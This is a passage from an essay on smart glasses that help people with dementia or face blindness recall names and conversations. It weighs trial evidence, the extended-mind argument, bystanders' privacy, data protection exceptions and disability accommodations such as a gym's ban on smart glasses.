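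Controlled trials are rare. *Usefulness of Wearable Cameras as a Tool to Enhance Chronic Disease Self-Management* reviewed 25 studies, most of which used the cameras to observe behaviour such as diet and exercise, and found only one randomised trial. In that trial, 16 people with brain injuries had seven weeks of training in managing goals, and those who also viewed SenseCam pictures improved more in cognitive skills than those who had the training alone. With so few participants, one or two unusual people could have changed the result, and the trial did not test whether anybody got better at recognising visitors.

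Reviewing the day can also harm memory. *Towards Augmented Human Memory* (Cinel, Cortis Mack and Ward, 2018) reports six experiments on an end-of-day review. In the first, people toured a university campus and learned about objects in different places. They then saw photographs of half the objects from half the places, and tried to name each object and recall a comment about it. Later they remembered those objects better, but they remembered the other objects from the same places worse than objects from places they had not reviewed. Glasses that chose a few highlights for the wearer to review each evening might weaken her memory of the rest of the day.

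Researchers have tested naming aids even less. In 2018, researchers from Cornell and Facebook described a phone app that used friends' tagged Facebook photos to tell blind people who was in front of the camera. Six people tried it in their daily lives. Most found it helpful, but they complained of poor accuracy and found it hard to aim the phone. Glasses would make aiming easier, since the camera follows the wearer's head. There seems to be no large controlled trial of glasses that name people for wearers with prosopagnosia. Such a trial would be most useful for measuring how often the glasses give a wrong name and whether the wearer notices.

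The most prominent current project is CrossSense, an app for smart glasses that won the £1 million Longitude Prize on Dementia in March 2026. It labels household objects and warns of dangers such as a hot hob, and its spoken assistant, Wispy, talks the wearer through tasks such as making tea. De Poli, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation by Design*, write that it helps users recognise people as well as objects. Harris (2026), in *University of Sussex scientist part of the winning team*, reports that "some users" improved in object naming, short-term memory and working memory. She does not give the number of users or mention a comparison group, so practice or encouragement could explain some of the gains. The company plans to release CrossSense in early 2027.

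Another entrant for the prize, from Khalifa University in the United Arab Emirates, is developing glasses called iMAGIC to help people recognise familiar faces. Alzheimer's Society's *Longitude Prize on Dementia* describes the glasses but gives no results.

### The argument from natural memory

*Acceptability of a lifelogging wearable camera in older adults* calls a wearable camera a "memory prosthesis". The comparison has moral force because few people would ask a customer to leave an artificial leg at the door. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the stronger claim that an object outside the body can be part of a person's mind.

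In their example, Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes useful information in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. In their view, a process that would count as thinking inside the head should also count when it happens outside.

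A defender of memory glasses can argue that they do for a wearer with dementia what the notebook does for Otto. Nobody needs permission to remember other people, the argument goes, so the wearer should not need it to remember them with her glasses.

Philosophers still dispute whether a tool can become part of someone's thinking. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argued that it does not do so merely because the person depends on it. But taking Otto's notebook would seriously wrong him even if it were only a tool, so the dispute matters less than it seems to.

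The comparison between glasses and Otto's notebook is weaker. Otto always has the notebook with him, can easily find things in it, trusts what he reads, and accepted the information at some earlier time, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this last condition was necessary. A gallery of friends whom the wearer has enrolled meets all four conditions fairly well, but continuous capture can fail the fourth. The glasses can record a conversation at the next table that the wearer never heard, so that she learns what was said for the first time when she finds it in a search that evening. She is also learning something new when a social network supplies the name of somebody she has never met.

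The glasses are also harder to trust than Otto's notebook. He can reread his own handwriting, but CNIL notes that wearers rarely get access to the raw data behind what an app shows them, which makes mistakes harder to find. A wearer with dementia may be the least able to notice that the glasses have given her the wrong name.

The last premise, that nobody needs permission to remember, depends partly on the limits of human memory. A recorded conversation, like a gallery of faces, does not fade, and other people can copy it, steal it or obtain it through a court. The recording would also contain remarks the woman in the station never noticed, and her husband could search it for every mention of a former boyfriend. If the company holding it were sold, the buyer could change the terms, as Meta did after buying Limitless. CNIL's compendium cites warnings that smart glasses are vulnerable to malware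 and data theft, and that small batteries and processors can limit encryption.

But Otto's notebook has some of these faults too. A thief can steal it, a court can order him to produce it, and the ink hardly fades. Yet few people think he needs a friend's permission to write down her address, so durability cannot be the whole objection. Otto writes a line when something matters to him, and doing so takes effort that the person opposite can see. Glasses that run all day record everyone with no effort from the wearer and no visible sign that they are recording.

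Clark and Chalmers also suggested that interfering with somebody's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person, which gives a venue good reason to hesitate before taking away a disabled customer's memory aid. The customer may still have duties to the people her aid records, since people have duties even about what they remember naturally. A doctor who remembers a patient's illness, for example, may not tell the neighbours about it.

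### Making the device more like memory

The defender can accept these differences and propose to remove them. The glasses would keep everything on the wearer's own phone, delete it after a time, and recognise only people who had agreed to be in the gallery.

Local storage would prevent the provider from selling the data or training AI on it, but a thief, a jealous partner or a court could still get the data from the phone. It also does not limit what the phone stores, which in Meta's dormant code included strangers' faces. A promise of local storage would protect bystanders much more if the provider also promised to delete strangers' face data immediately.

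Deciding when the data should expire is harder. People tend to forget trivial things and remember what mattered, whereas a fixed deadline deletes both. If the woman's glasses deleted every conversation after 30 days, they could have reminded her of the operation only if she had met the man again within a month. The glasses could instead delete the recording after a day and keep one line about his mother, but that line is the part he would least like others to read. A wearer with dementia may need old information most, and a short deadline would delete it. Regulators are unlikely to accept indefinite storage. CNIL cites the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection authority, as saying that several jurisdictions prohibit storing data "just in case" it proves useful.

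A gallery limited to people who have agreed to be recognized works best for wearers with prosopagnosia. The wearer can ask her friends and colleagues, they can change their minds, and she needs no record of what anyone said. Dementia complicates consent because a relative may have to set up the gallery, and the wearer may not be able to explain to a visitor what her glasses do. In either case, the software has to check strangers' faces against the gallery.

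These limits therefore make a good case for glasses that supply names. The case for glasses that help the wearer recall conversations is weaker, because the record that helps the wearer also exposes the other person.

### Exceptions in data protection law

Hamburg's data protection authority has made Europe's clearest allowance for disabled wearers. According to PPC Land, it accepts that visually impaired people may have a legitimate interest in using the glasses to find their way, identify objects and take part in social life, and that this interest could outweigh a bystander's in some cases. The authority adds that such wearers are often recognisable by a cane, a guide dog or an armband.

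Bystanders can see from a cane that the wearer is blind, but not that her glasses contain a camera. Prosopagnosia and early dementia have no such visible sign. A more serious limit on the allowance is that legitimate interest cannot justify face recognition under Article 9 of the GDPR, so Hamburg's reasoning could let a blind wearer's glasses describe the people in a room but not name them. To name them, she would need their explicit consent or the household exemption. An EU country could also pass a law permitting this under Article 9's exception for substantial public interest, with safeguards for bystanders.

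In Britain, Animorph, the co-operative behind the CrossSense app, entered the ICO's regulatory sandbox in September 2024, according to the ICO's *Current projects*. In this programme, the ICO advises organisations while they develop a product. CrossSense processes data locally to keep sensitive information under the wearer's control. Animorph still had to work out how to update the system, how to measure its performance without collecting personal data, and what would happen if processing later moved to the cloud.

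In its application, which the ICO has published with parts blacked out, Animorph asked how to obtain valid consent from people with dementia and how to collect as little data as possible. The legible parts do not mention carers or visitors. A paid carer may spend hours a day in front of the camera and can't easily object if the job depends on accepting it. Still, a private home is the easiest place for an exception, because few people come in and the family can warn them. That will no longer apply if the glasses are used outside the home, as one woman who uses them hopes they will be, according to the Alzheimer's Society. The ICO's sandbox news page listed no report on the project's results by July 2026.

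### The exemption in California's bill

SB 1130 would have exempted disabled people who used assistive technology for daily activities or for needs related to their disability. The text, which GovBuddy reproduces, took its definition of disability from the federal Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 and did not require the wearer to carry proof.

A wearer with prosopagnosia (face blindness) would hardly have needed the bill's exemption for disabled wearers, since the bill did not cover glasses that deleted each picture after finding a name. The exemption mattered more for someone with dementia who wanted a record of what her doctor said. The bill would have let her record the appointment without the doctor's consent, though California's older law on confidential conversations would still have applied.

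The exemption covered the criminal rules for wearers, but not the separate duty on makers to include a recording signal. A disabled wearer could have recorded without asking, but the people around her would still have had some notice. This is a sensible compromise, though blind bystanders cannot see a light and would benefit from a signal they can hear.

Exceptions can also help companies that want to sell to everybody. Meta once proposed to introduce its face recognition feature at a conference for the blind before a general release, but MacRumors (2026) notes that the company did not carry out the plan. An exception tied to the wearer's need, as in SB 1130, would not have covered the general release.

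### A gym that forbids smart glasses

Suppose a man with severe prosopagnosia joins a gym that bans smart glasses throughout the building. He trains with the same partner every week and takes a class with about ten regulars. He loses many of his usual clues there because people tie their hair back and wear similar clothes. He wants his glasses to name these people, all of whom have agreed to be in his gallery.

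A man with prosopagnosia has a reasonable argument under disability law that a venue should admit him with face-recognition glasses. In the United States, the ADA requires businesses open to the public, including gyms, to make reasonable modifications to their policies for disabled customers, unless a change would fundamentally alter what they offer. Britain's Equality Act 2010 imposes a similar duty to make reasonable adjustments. Under either law, he would have to show that his condition limits his life enough to count as a disability. No court seems to have decided whether a venue must admit such glasses.

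The gym could limit its ban to the changing room, letting him wear the glasses in the exercise areas and requiring him to lock them away before he goes in to change. He can manage without names for ten minutes, and a camera there could seriously harm other members. The gym might also offer name badges for staff, or ask the instructor to greet him by name. Those measures would be enough if he only needed to find the instructor, but they would not help him recognise his training partner across a busy room.

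Other members could still object that his glasses scan their faces, and the gym would have to trust that the software deletes strangers' templates.

To get the exception, he also has to tell somebody why he needs it. American rules on service dogs show one way to limit what a business asks. When the need is not obvious, staff may ask whether the dog is required because of a disability and what task it performs, but they may not ask about the disability itself or demand documents. These questions would work less well for glasses. A man who truthfully answers that the glasses tell him who people are has more or less disclosed his condition. But if staff ask only whether he needs them because of a disability, a man who wants to film women can lie and say yes.

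The gym could avoid the question by approving devices instead of people. It might admit any glasses that an independent tester had certified as unable to save or send pictures and able to recognise only enrolled faces. Anyone could wear them, so they would reveal nothing about a member's health. But people who merely find names hard to remember could wear them too, so more members would have their faces scanned. The rule would not help a wearer with dementia whose glasses have to store conversations. Staff would also need a reliable mark on the frame to identify certified glasses, and no such certificate appears to exist.

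Until one does, a private arrangement is probably the best the gym can offer. The man could explain his need once to a manager, who would tell the other staff only that he may wear the glasses. Members who know about the ban may still guess that he has a disability when they see him wearing them. His training partner will already know, because the man had to explain why he wanted his partner's face in the gallery.
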